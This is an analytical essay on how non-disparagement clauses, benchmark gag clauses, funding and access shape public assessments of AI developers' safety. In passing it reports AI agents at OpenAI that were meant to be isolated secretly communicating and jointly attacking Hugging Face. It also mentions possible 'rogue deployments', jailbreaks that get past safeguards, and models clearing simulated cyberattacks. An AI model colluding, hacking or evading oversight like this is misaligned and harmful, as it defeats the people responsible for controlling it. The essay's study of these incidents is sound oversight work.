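The AI industry has little experience with professional codes but much with voluntary promises by companies. These promises apply to companies, not to the researchers who work for them or write about them, so they are only indirect evidence about a restraint norm, but they do show how written commitments fare in this industry when nobody can enforce them.

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. The average score in that area was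 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so some may be better protected than they look. The scores are more reliable as a measure of whether outsiders can check the commitments, and outsiders mostly can't check the ones on security. Some companies that scored well might have done the same things without promising.

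Anthropic changed a more demanding promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safety measures for increasingly capable models, had pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), gives the reason in its title. The company makes a serious argument that if one careful developer stops while others continue, it loses its influence over the technology and the dangerous models are built anyway.

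Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, rejected that account. She called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" and said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". She had always had a low opinion of the policy, which she thought focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harm that chatbots do now. Her claim about motive is hard to test, and it does not really conflict with the company's account, since a firm can believe that pausing alone would be useless and also be glad to keep selling.

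The pledge had a foreseeable weakness. How much Anthropic would sacrifice by keeping it depended on how fast its competitors moved, which Anthropic did not control. In an early post about such commitments, AI Lab Watch recommended that a company in this position promise to act if it gets assurance that all the other leading developers will do the same, and explain what would count as assurance. Anthropic's new condition depends instead on its own lead and requires nothing of other developers. AI Lab Watch also wanted companies to distinguish plans from binding commitments, since readers tend to confuse the two.

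The written pledge still had some value. Anthropic had to change it in public, and critics could compare the old text with the new. Similarly, xAI's breach of its own limit on lying was visible because it had published a number. A company that had promised only to "act responsibly" could have made either decision without anyone noticing.

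## Contracts, confidentiality and unnamed results

A researcher who breaks a contract can lose money or a job, or be sued, while ignoring an unenforced code risks little more than some colleagues' good opinion. The contract may also be secret. Some former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had promised not to criticise the company and not to reveal that promise.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was likely worth millions of dollars.

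The practice went back to at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous aysja (2024). Aysja also read the agreement as banning anything else that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, though another participant in the discussion asked where in the text this ban appeared. The wider reading would matter most to people who went into policy work, since advice to regulate OpenAI could hurt its finances without disparaging it.

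*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said that he had not known about it but should have. His reply is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI punished its critics, but not to the charge that it deterred them. Departing employees could read the clause but had no way to know that the company would never use it, so Kokotajlo risked his equity when he refused to sign.

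OpenAI backed down within about a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company confirmed it was releasing most former employees from the clause. It also told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and notified current staff of the change. The release excluded mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving. Forum participants guessed that these mostly covered the group who had left to found Anthropic. If so, some leaders of OpenAI's closest competitor had a contractual reason to avoid criticising it, and readers could easily have taken any restraint for professional courtesy.

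### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement clauses, on milder terms. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda describes signing one when he left in mid-2022 after six months as a researcher there. He received cash in return and had no equity for the company to threaten. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing the deal. When the subject came up online, he asked to be released, and Anthropic freed him from both the ban on criticism and the duty to keep the ban secret.

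Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then wrote that the company had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June 2024. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

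A critic who had seen some of the agreements called that last remark a lie, because they had plainly forbidden signatories to mention the clause. The critic was right that "unclear" was a poor description of at least some of the agreements, including Nanda's. In a follow-up, McCandlish wrote that people could now speak about having signed "regardless of whether there was a non-disclosure previously preventing it". Being allowed to disclose a clause did not release anyone from it. Nanda got his release by asking, and Anthropic said it would keep honouring its obligations under mutual agreements.

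Defenders of ordinary severance clauses point out that a disgruntled former employee can tell a one-sided story in public, and that a company's lawyers may advise it not to answer. The employee can also refuse to sign and lose only a few weeks' or months' extra pay. This is a fair defence of paying for silence, but not of taking away what someone has already earned. Still, the public learns no more from a person who sold the right to criticise Anthropic for a modest sum than from one who kept quiet to protect a fortune in OpenAI equity. A small sum may even buy more silence, because people who are offered it may not stop to think, as Nanda admits he did not.

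### Telling a duty from a choice

Asking people whether a contract is keeping them silent does not work when the clause itself is secret. While the OpenAI agreement was in force, a former employee who had signed it could not truthfully explain their silence without breaking it. Even after the release, outsiders could not tell who had received the emails.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposes that former employees who are free to criticise the company say so publicly, so that readers can draw conclusions about those who never do. This works because a contract can forbid people to reveal that they are bound by it, but it is much harder to force them to claim falsely that they are free.

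How much readers can conclude depends on how many of the free people bother to respond. Suppose that half of a company's former employees are still bound, and that a fifth of the free ones post a declaration. For someone who has posted nothing, the probability of being bound is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56,

hardly more than the 50 percent the reader started with. If nine in ten of the free people declared it, the figure would be

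0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

When the post appeared, few people had publicly confirmed their release from promises not to criticise OpenAI. One commenter found it unsurprising that most people would not make a public statement, whatever their contracts allowed. Another could accept silence from ordinary staff, but not from people who had moved into policy or model evaluation. That commenter thought an active promise not to criticise OpenAI should disqualify someone from most jobs in those fields. People in those fields do seem to have had more reason to answer, so their silence was more informative.

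A third participant came close to stating the restraint norm, writing that people in policy or safety roles should usually avoid strong opinions on any given company. But the commenter added that if one of them felt compelled to speak, a hidden personal incentive not to would be a serious matter. A supporter of restraint cannot consistently go much further than this, because a norm of discretion asks people to use their judgement, and they cannot do that if they have already promised a company never to criticise it.

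Now that both companies have loosened their terms, it is more useful for a journalist or a hiring panel to ask a former employee directly, "Does any agreement limit what you may say about this developer?" If the answer is a clear "no", their silence is more likely to be professional caution, though they may still fear for their job prospects. A refusal to answer is a reason to suspect a contract. There is also more reason to suspect one when a former employee criticises every developer except their old one than when they never name anybody.

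### Confidentiality

A confidentiality agreement protects information, unlike a non-disparagement clause, which restricts opinions. Confidentiality agreements usually cover staff, contractors and outside evaluators, and often still apply after the work ends. An employer can dismiss current staff who breach one and sue former staff. OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for such a breach, which they dispute.

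Developers have better reasons for confidentiality than for bans on criticism. Their model designs are worth a great deal to competitors, and a description of how to get past a safeguard could help an attacker. But confidentiality agreements can leave former employees free to say they think a company is reckless, yet unable to describe the meeting or test result that convinced them. Readers then get a verdict without findings, the reverse of what the findings-only rule recommends, and may blame the employees for vagueness that the contract required.

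A private contract generally cannot legally stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities. This helps less with AI because, as the "right to warn" letter noted, many of the risks are not yet regulated. Protection for a confidential report to an official also may not extend to a public safety assessment.

### The DeWitt clause

The contracts above apply to people who have worked for or with a developer. The software industry also uses a much broader restriction, a licence term that forbids customers to publish test results. It is known as the DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who pioneered database testing. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, calls it a "benchmark result gag clause" and notes that it is unusual for one person to cause a standard contract term. DeWitt himself was in favour of publishing benchmarks.

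A DeWitt clause lets a vendor treat publishing benchmark results without its permission as a breach of contract, even if the results are correct. Oracle had such a clause, and nearly every other database vendor followed, according to SingleStore's *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*. The clause applies to anyone who accepts the licence, including a professor who buys a copy only to test it.

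Researchers responded by hiding the names. They compared their own systems with "DBMS-X" or "DB-A", labels for commercial products that readers could not identify with certainty. Readers could still see that a new method beat a typical commercial system by a given margin. But the results were nearly useless to a customer choosing between products, and other researchers could not repeat the test without knowing which product was tested.

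Some results are never published in any form. Cube's *DeWitt Clause, or Can You Benchmark a Database* explains that people avoid publishing tests of products with the clause, and that some do not run tests because they could not publish the results. Open-source licences cannot contain such a clause, so anyone may publish an embarrassing test of an open-source database, while the vendor of a paid competitor can block publication of a similar test. A reader who counted published complaints would therefore conclude that the open-source product was worse.

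The DeWitt clause spread by imitation because, as Cube points out, vendors without it feel at a disadvantage once a competitor has it. Vendors have also copied each other in dropping it. In November 2021, Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for database benchmarking* announced that the company was removing the clause from its terms and adding a "DeWitt Embrace Clause". By that month, Snowflake's terms had no DeWitt clause either. Snowflake, which was defending a benchmark result at the time, pointed out that anyone could repeat the test by signing up and spending about $300. SingleStore later dropped its own clause and listed IBM, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS among the companies and services that supported open benchmarking.

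SingleStore said that it had included its clause when it started because that was the industry standard, and that it had never used it. Altman similarly says that OpenAI never carried out its equity threat. The lack of enforcement does not show that either term was harmless, since researchers who obeyed it gave the company no occasion to enforce it. The vendors' explanations for changing their terms also deserve some scepticism, because they serve as advertisements too, and a company that expects to win a benchmark has an obvious reason to allow one.

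An AI developer could also use a contract to ban the publication of test results. Anyone who subscribes to a chatbot accepts a contract, so the ban would cover even independent testers like the one who tried out Grok 4. Reasonable rules could deter testers too. A developer has good cause to forbid users to ask for help with chemical weapons, but read literally, that rule also covers a tester who asks in order to see whether the model refuses. One proposed remedy is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue or ban researchers who test its models in good faith. Deciding who counts as a researcher is difficult. A developer that makes the decision itself can leave out its critics, but without any vetting, anyone who wants a dangerous recipe can claim to be testing.

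### Colours and names at the AI Security Institute

In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published results for five models that were already in public use, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Like "DBMS-X", these labels hid the products' names. AISI said it had anonymised the models but did not say why, and there is no sign that a licence clause was the reason.

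Even without the names, a minister deciding whether to worry about AI in general could learn a good deal from the findings. The institute tested four of the five models with simple attacks meant to get round their safeguards, and all four answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Most of the five models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates.

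The differences between the models were much less useful. Without any attack, most of the models complied with few harmful requests, but Green complied with up to 28 percent of those in the institute's private set. AISI did not tell the public which company had made Green, though it gave each company the detailed findings for its own model. The anonymity was also fairly weak. Some of the tests were public, so a determined reader could have run them on the most likely models and tried to match the scores.

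AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published three months earlier, offers some clues to the institute's reasons. It promised only "a select portion" of results and mentioned limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The institute also kept details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. None of this clearly requires the institute to withhold the name of a publicly available chatbot.

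The need for cooperation may have been a stronger reason. In the same month, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported a criticism by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that the government's testers could access models only if the companies agreed. The five models were already public, but the AI Safety Institute also wanted to test future models before release. An evaluator in that position might well avoid embarrassing the companies it depends on. This is a guess about motive, which the AI Safety Institute has not confirmed.

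By 2026 AISI was naming the models it evaluated. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* identifies Anthropic as the developer and compares the model with other named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment.

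The institute later reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos had completed all its attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The same article says the institute also found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" its earlier estimate of how fast such abilities were growing. Because the reports named the models, readers could follow one model family from a partial failure to a complete success within months, which a label like "Purple" would have prevented.

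AISI did not start using names in every publication. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, combines results from many systems and says it aims to show broad trends and "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". This is the closest thing to a stated reason for leaving names out, and it makes sense for a report on the whole industry. It suggests that AISI decides whether to name systems or aggregate results based on each publication's purpose.

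A high hacking score is also easier for a developer to accept than a high score for giving in to harmful requests, because it shows that the model is powerful, which a company may be happy for customers to know. The named reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are therefore weaker evidence of the institute's independence than a named version of the 2024 safeguard results would have been.

The institute has been much more consistent about overall verdicts. Its February 2024 policy said that its tests were not comprehensive and that it did not aim "to designate any system as 'safe'". When it published results in May, it warned that they gave no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. The 2026 report on Mythos Preview does not repeat that warning, but it limits its conclusions in a similar way. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute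 could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The institute has moved away from the no-names version of the restraint norm but still largely follows the findings-only version.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The fullest public account of what an outside evaluator agrees to comes from the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigate how its agents had carried out the attack. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did, and calls the outsiders' access an additional voluntary step.

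*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out in unusual detail the terms that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on 29 July. OpenAI chose the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides settled on seven questions, on topics such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

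The agreement excluded several questions that readers might have thought more important. The investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had broken into the company's systems, or whether the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's own 37-page report covered more of the story, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the investigators did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

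The 91-page outside report contains no verdict on OpenAI's safeguards because the investigators had agreed not to examine them, so its silence does not indicate a favourable opinion. Someone who read only a news summary could easily assume that the investigators had looked and found nothing wrong.

METR had recently described the access a thorough investigation would need, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the requirements. The access METR received met some of them.

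| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5 percent of the agents, but not the internal model behind the other 95 percent |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
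| The ability to search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data.

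OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. The original plan was two days on OpenAI's premises, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could have left out agents that behaved differently. After the investigators noted the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule and partly overlapping with the first set. The investigators worked on site for six days in all. They had some leverage because they could report that their data were incomplete, and OpenAI presumably preferred a report without that statement.

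Wijk and colleagues could not read all this material, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They took no payment from OpenAI but did accept free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000.

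OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but the company could remove any other information that was not already public. In principle, this was close to a veto, because almost everything they had learned was private. OpenAI used the power to protect what it regarded as intellectual property. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version of the report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the internal model had been trained and used.

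The main safeguard against abuse of that power was a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators describe the cut, the investigators could have changed the statement to say so. As with the declarations by OpenAI's former employees, readers can learn something from whether the statement is there, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

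The review evidently did not keep unwelcome findings out of the report, which describes how about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and how about 700 of them joined the attack. But a company can influence a report without deleting facts. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places.

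METR also depends on good relations with developers. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This is an unusually direct admission that an evaluator's need for future access can shape what it publishes. The agreement did not require them to disclose this, and its text alone would not have revealed it.

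## How commercial ties affect who speaks

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but its need for future access still affected what its investigators wrote. Commercial ties can therefore matter even without payment. They may affect what people think of a developer, whether they say it, or whom the developer invites to investigate.

### Five kinds of tie

Salary and shares are the most direct ties. People who own part of a company lose money if their warning lowers its value, and they may not be free to sell or give away their shares. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, writes that OpenAI gave her only occasional chances to sell her shares and did not let her donate them or give them to a colleague. In September 2021 she instead made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of them.

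Some people think safety staff should hold no shares in their employer. When one researcher took a job that involved assessing Claude's character, a critic asked online why anyone in that position would accept shares that could lose a great deal of value if the assessment went badly. One reply is that without shares, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and good researchers who care about money as well as safety would take the better-paid work.

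Grants can tie a nonprofit to a developer indirectly. The nonprofit may take no money from the developer but depend on a donor who owns part of the company. The donor may never ask for anything in return, but the staff will usually know where the money comes from.

Evaluators may also charge the developer for their work, as accountants charge the companies they audit, or they may accept free access, including unreleased models, computing credit and conversations with staff. Free access may be the stronger tie, because an evaluator can replace a lost fee with a grant, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

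The hardest tie to see is the hope of a job, which disclosure forms don't normally cover. A doctoral student who wants to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to be polite about the company now. People also move in the other direction. Barnes says METR has to compete with developers for staff because its work requires people who understand the latest safety research.

### Bias, silence and selection

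Commercial ties can affect public judgements of a developer's safety in three ways. A tie can bias an assessor by changing what they believe. It can also lead to selective silence, where the tie doesn't change the assessor's view but they keep it private if the developer would dislike it. The third way is selection, which happens before the assessment, when a developer picks assessors who already think well of it or people who distrust the developer never apply.

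Suppose ten people assess a developer, and five of them have ties to it. Four of the five with ties and four of the five without conclude that the developer is unsafe, so the ties have not affected anyone's judgement. But if the four critics with ties keep quiet, the public hears four negative views and two positive ones, and the negative share falls from 80 to 67 percent.

The same ten people could produce quite different public records.

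| What happens | Negative views | Positive views | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says what they think | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| The four critics with ties stay silent | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Their ties convince those four that the developer is safe | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| The public hears only three assessors chosen by the developer, including both who approve | 1 | 2 | 33% |

The fall from 80 to 67 percent would be much larger if more of the experts had ties. If eight of the ten had ties, including seven of the eight critics, and those seven stayed silent, the public would hear one negative view and two positive ones. Most published opinions would call the developer safe even though most experts thought it unsafe.

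A reader who knows how many people assessed the developer can partly correct for this. In the original example, four people said nothing, so the true negative share could be anywhere from 40 percent, if all four were admirers, to 80 percent, if all four were critics. That range is wide, but using it is better than being falsely confident in 67 percent.

The reader could also count only the assessors without ties. Four of those five are negative, which gives the right answer here. In practice, assessors without ties may know less, because access often comes with a tie, and some may have avoided ties because they already distrusted the company.

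To measure selective silence among AI researchers, someone would have to ask them anonymously what they think of each developer and compare the answers with what they have published. Counting public critics with and without commercial ties is not enough, since an employee who doesn't criticize the company may approve of it.

### Evidence from finance, auditing and medicine

Financial analysts have an unusually clear conflict of interest. An investment bank may underwrite a company's first sale of shares, selling them to investors for a fee, while the bank's analysts advise investors on whether to buy. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Michaely and Womack studied companies that first sold shares in 1990 and 1991. Soon after the sale, analysts at the lead underwriters issued about 50 percent more "buy" recommendations than analysts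 elsewhere. The shares they recommended then did worse than those recommended by analysts whose banks had no part in the sale.

Selection could explain some of the extra enthusiasm, because a company may choose a bank that already admires it. But if that bank's analysts had good judgement, the shares they recommended should not have done worse than those recommended by other analysts. Michaely and Womack concluded that the underwriters' analysts were biased and that investors did not fully allow for the bias. They could test the analysts' advice against later share prices. Verdicts on AI developers are harder to test, because researchers would have to wait for accidents and might never learn whether a developer that had none was careful or lucky.

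A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

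Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the trial made the main changes together, its results cannot separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of their fear of a recheck. It is still the most encouraging evidence for people designing AI evaluations, because the same profession in the same state became far more honest within two years. However, a recheck can measure a chimney's emissions again, and no equivalent instrument exists for deciding whether an AI launch was reckless.

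Assessors with commercial ties may not realise they are biased. In experiments reported in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), people valued a company while acting for its buyer or its seller. They then gave a private estimate and were paid for accuracy. These estimates still leaned towards their own side, which suggests they believed the estimates were accurate.

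Promising in advance to quit under certain conditions may not protect a person's judgement from commercial ties. One Anthropic employee listed the events that would make him quit, some before he joined and others as new topics came up, and resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. One trigger was a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or misleading the public about it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, a critic asked why the rewrite did not count as a trigger. One could reasonably think it did not, since the company followed its own procedure for changes. But the employee still has to judge whether a trigger has been met, and his pay and shares might affect that judgement as much as they would have affected a decision to quit made without the list.

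Medicine has the most data on the effects of commercial ties. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. Drug and device studies with industry sponsors were 27 percent more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies looked no worse on most standard measures of quality. A sponsor can get favourable results without falsifying any, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or by leaving a disappointing study unpublished.

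Sponsored studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that matched their results. If the same is true in AI, readers should discount an assessor's overall verdict more than the test results behind it. This gives some support to the findings-only rule for assessors with commercial ties.

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can make people's judgments less accurate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than without the disclosure.

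The advisers may have felt that warning their clients gave them permission to exaggerate, or they may have expected clients to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate. A researcher who writes "I work at a competitor, so make of this what you will" could exaggerate for the same reasons. But the advisers in the experiment were anonymous and met their clients once, whereas AI researchers have reputations to lose and their readers can often check the facts. Disclosure also doesn't address selective silence, since someone who publishes nothing has nowhere to disclose their ties.

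### Hidden funding for a mathematics test

Readers could not allow for the commercial tie in the FrontierMath case because they did not know about it. FrontierMath is a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It measures ability, not safety, but the case shows how a developer can pay for a test that outsiders believe is independent.

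In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the FrontierMath problems, up from about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the work, and the first four versions of its paper had not mentioned the company, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post by someone who had worked on the project. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and The Decoder reports the post's claim that they did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised after the complaint and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune (2025)).

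Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of OpenAI's sponsorship. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the sponsorship publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was responsible for failing to inform them properly.

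OpenAI could also see the problems and their solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on those 50 problems (The Decoder).

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and Epoch AI remained free to publish evaluations of any model, including OpenAI's. The harm was that mathematicians contributed without knowing whom their work would help, and that for the first weeks readers thought the test was independent of OpenAI. Epoch promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and data access from the start. It still takes money from large AI companies such as Google. It now discloses this on its fundraising page, where it adds that most of its income comes from grants and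 donations.

### Donors who hold shares

Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, were early investors in Anthropic and are major donors to AI safety groups. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer.

He defends the policy on three grounds. First, well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors without him. Second, his giving rises and falls with his wealth. Third, his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares are likely to be worth the most. He concedes to critics that an investment can signal approval, and says this gave him pause. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid sending that signal and partly to avoid becoming biased in the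 company's favour in his thoughts and speech.

Tallinn argues mostly about whether his investment speeds up AI, which does little to address the worry about his grantees. If his giving depends on his wealth, and his wealth depends partly on Anthropic, then a safety group that damages Anthropic's prospects may also shrink its own future budget. The effect of any single report must be tiny, since few criticisms change the value of a company that size. A grantee's fear of annoying the donor could easily matter more, even if the fear is groundless. One newcomer to the field reported hearing complaints that Moskovitz's grant-making organisation made people reluctant to campaign for AI laws that might hurt Anthropic. This is hearsay, so it is weak evidence that anyone held back.

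A donor with shares in AI companies can also argue that the alternative may be no donor at all, though Tallinn does not make this argument. Many early funders of AI risk research also took AI companies seriously enough to invest in them. A rule against accepting their money would have left some safety groups with very little funding.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR has some of the strictest funding rules among evaluators. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading developers. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months (METR's *Updates*).

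The rules leave two gaps. METR uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies. Its list of supporters also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants Tallinn helps finance, and a ban on donations from employees doesn't cover him because he is an outside investor. The free credit is probably the smaller worry, because METR has $71 million in commitments and could pay for much of its own computing.

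David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* adds that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do good by rational calculation. METR's funding rules answer the criticism about direct payment, but they do not cover friendships or shared beliefs. A rule excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would also exclude much of the relevant expertise. Sacks is a venture capitalist who blames talk of slowing AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)), so readers have reason to ask about his interests too.

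Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite approach to payment. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result and other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and it removes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. A fixed fee is visible and does not reward a favorable verdict in the current evaluation. But the client still decides whether to hire Apollo again, which gives Apollo an incentive to please it. The Gujarat trial removed that incentive by assigning auditors at random.

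Nobody has yet found a way to fund evaluators that has no drawbacks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A central fund like the one in Gujarat would be an obvious candidate if someone other than the developers controlled it.

Rules about money also do not stop an evaluator from worrying about access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal model and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to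 stop. No company had the right to approve the public report.

METR explains in a footnote how it tried to stay on good terms with the companies. It let any participant withdraw secretly before approving the use of its information, and set a fairly high bar for contesting the companies' redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions.

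A careful evaluator with no ties might also leave out a weak and irrelevant claim. The footnote does not settle the important question of whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that was flattering. The option of secret withdrawal is more troubling because it allows selection that readers cannot detect. The report would look the same if a fifth company had joined the pilot, disliked what METR was finding and left.

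### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would see far more than outsiders can, but they would also depend on the company for their desks, computers and much of their information.

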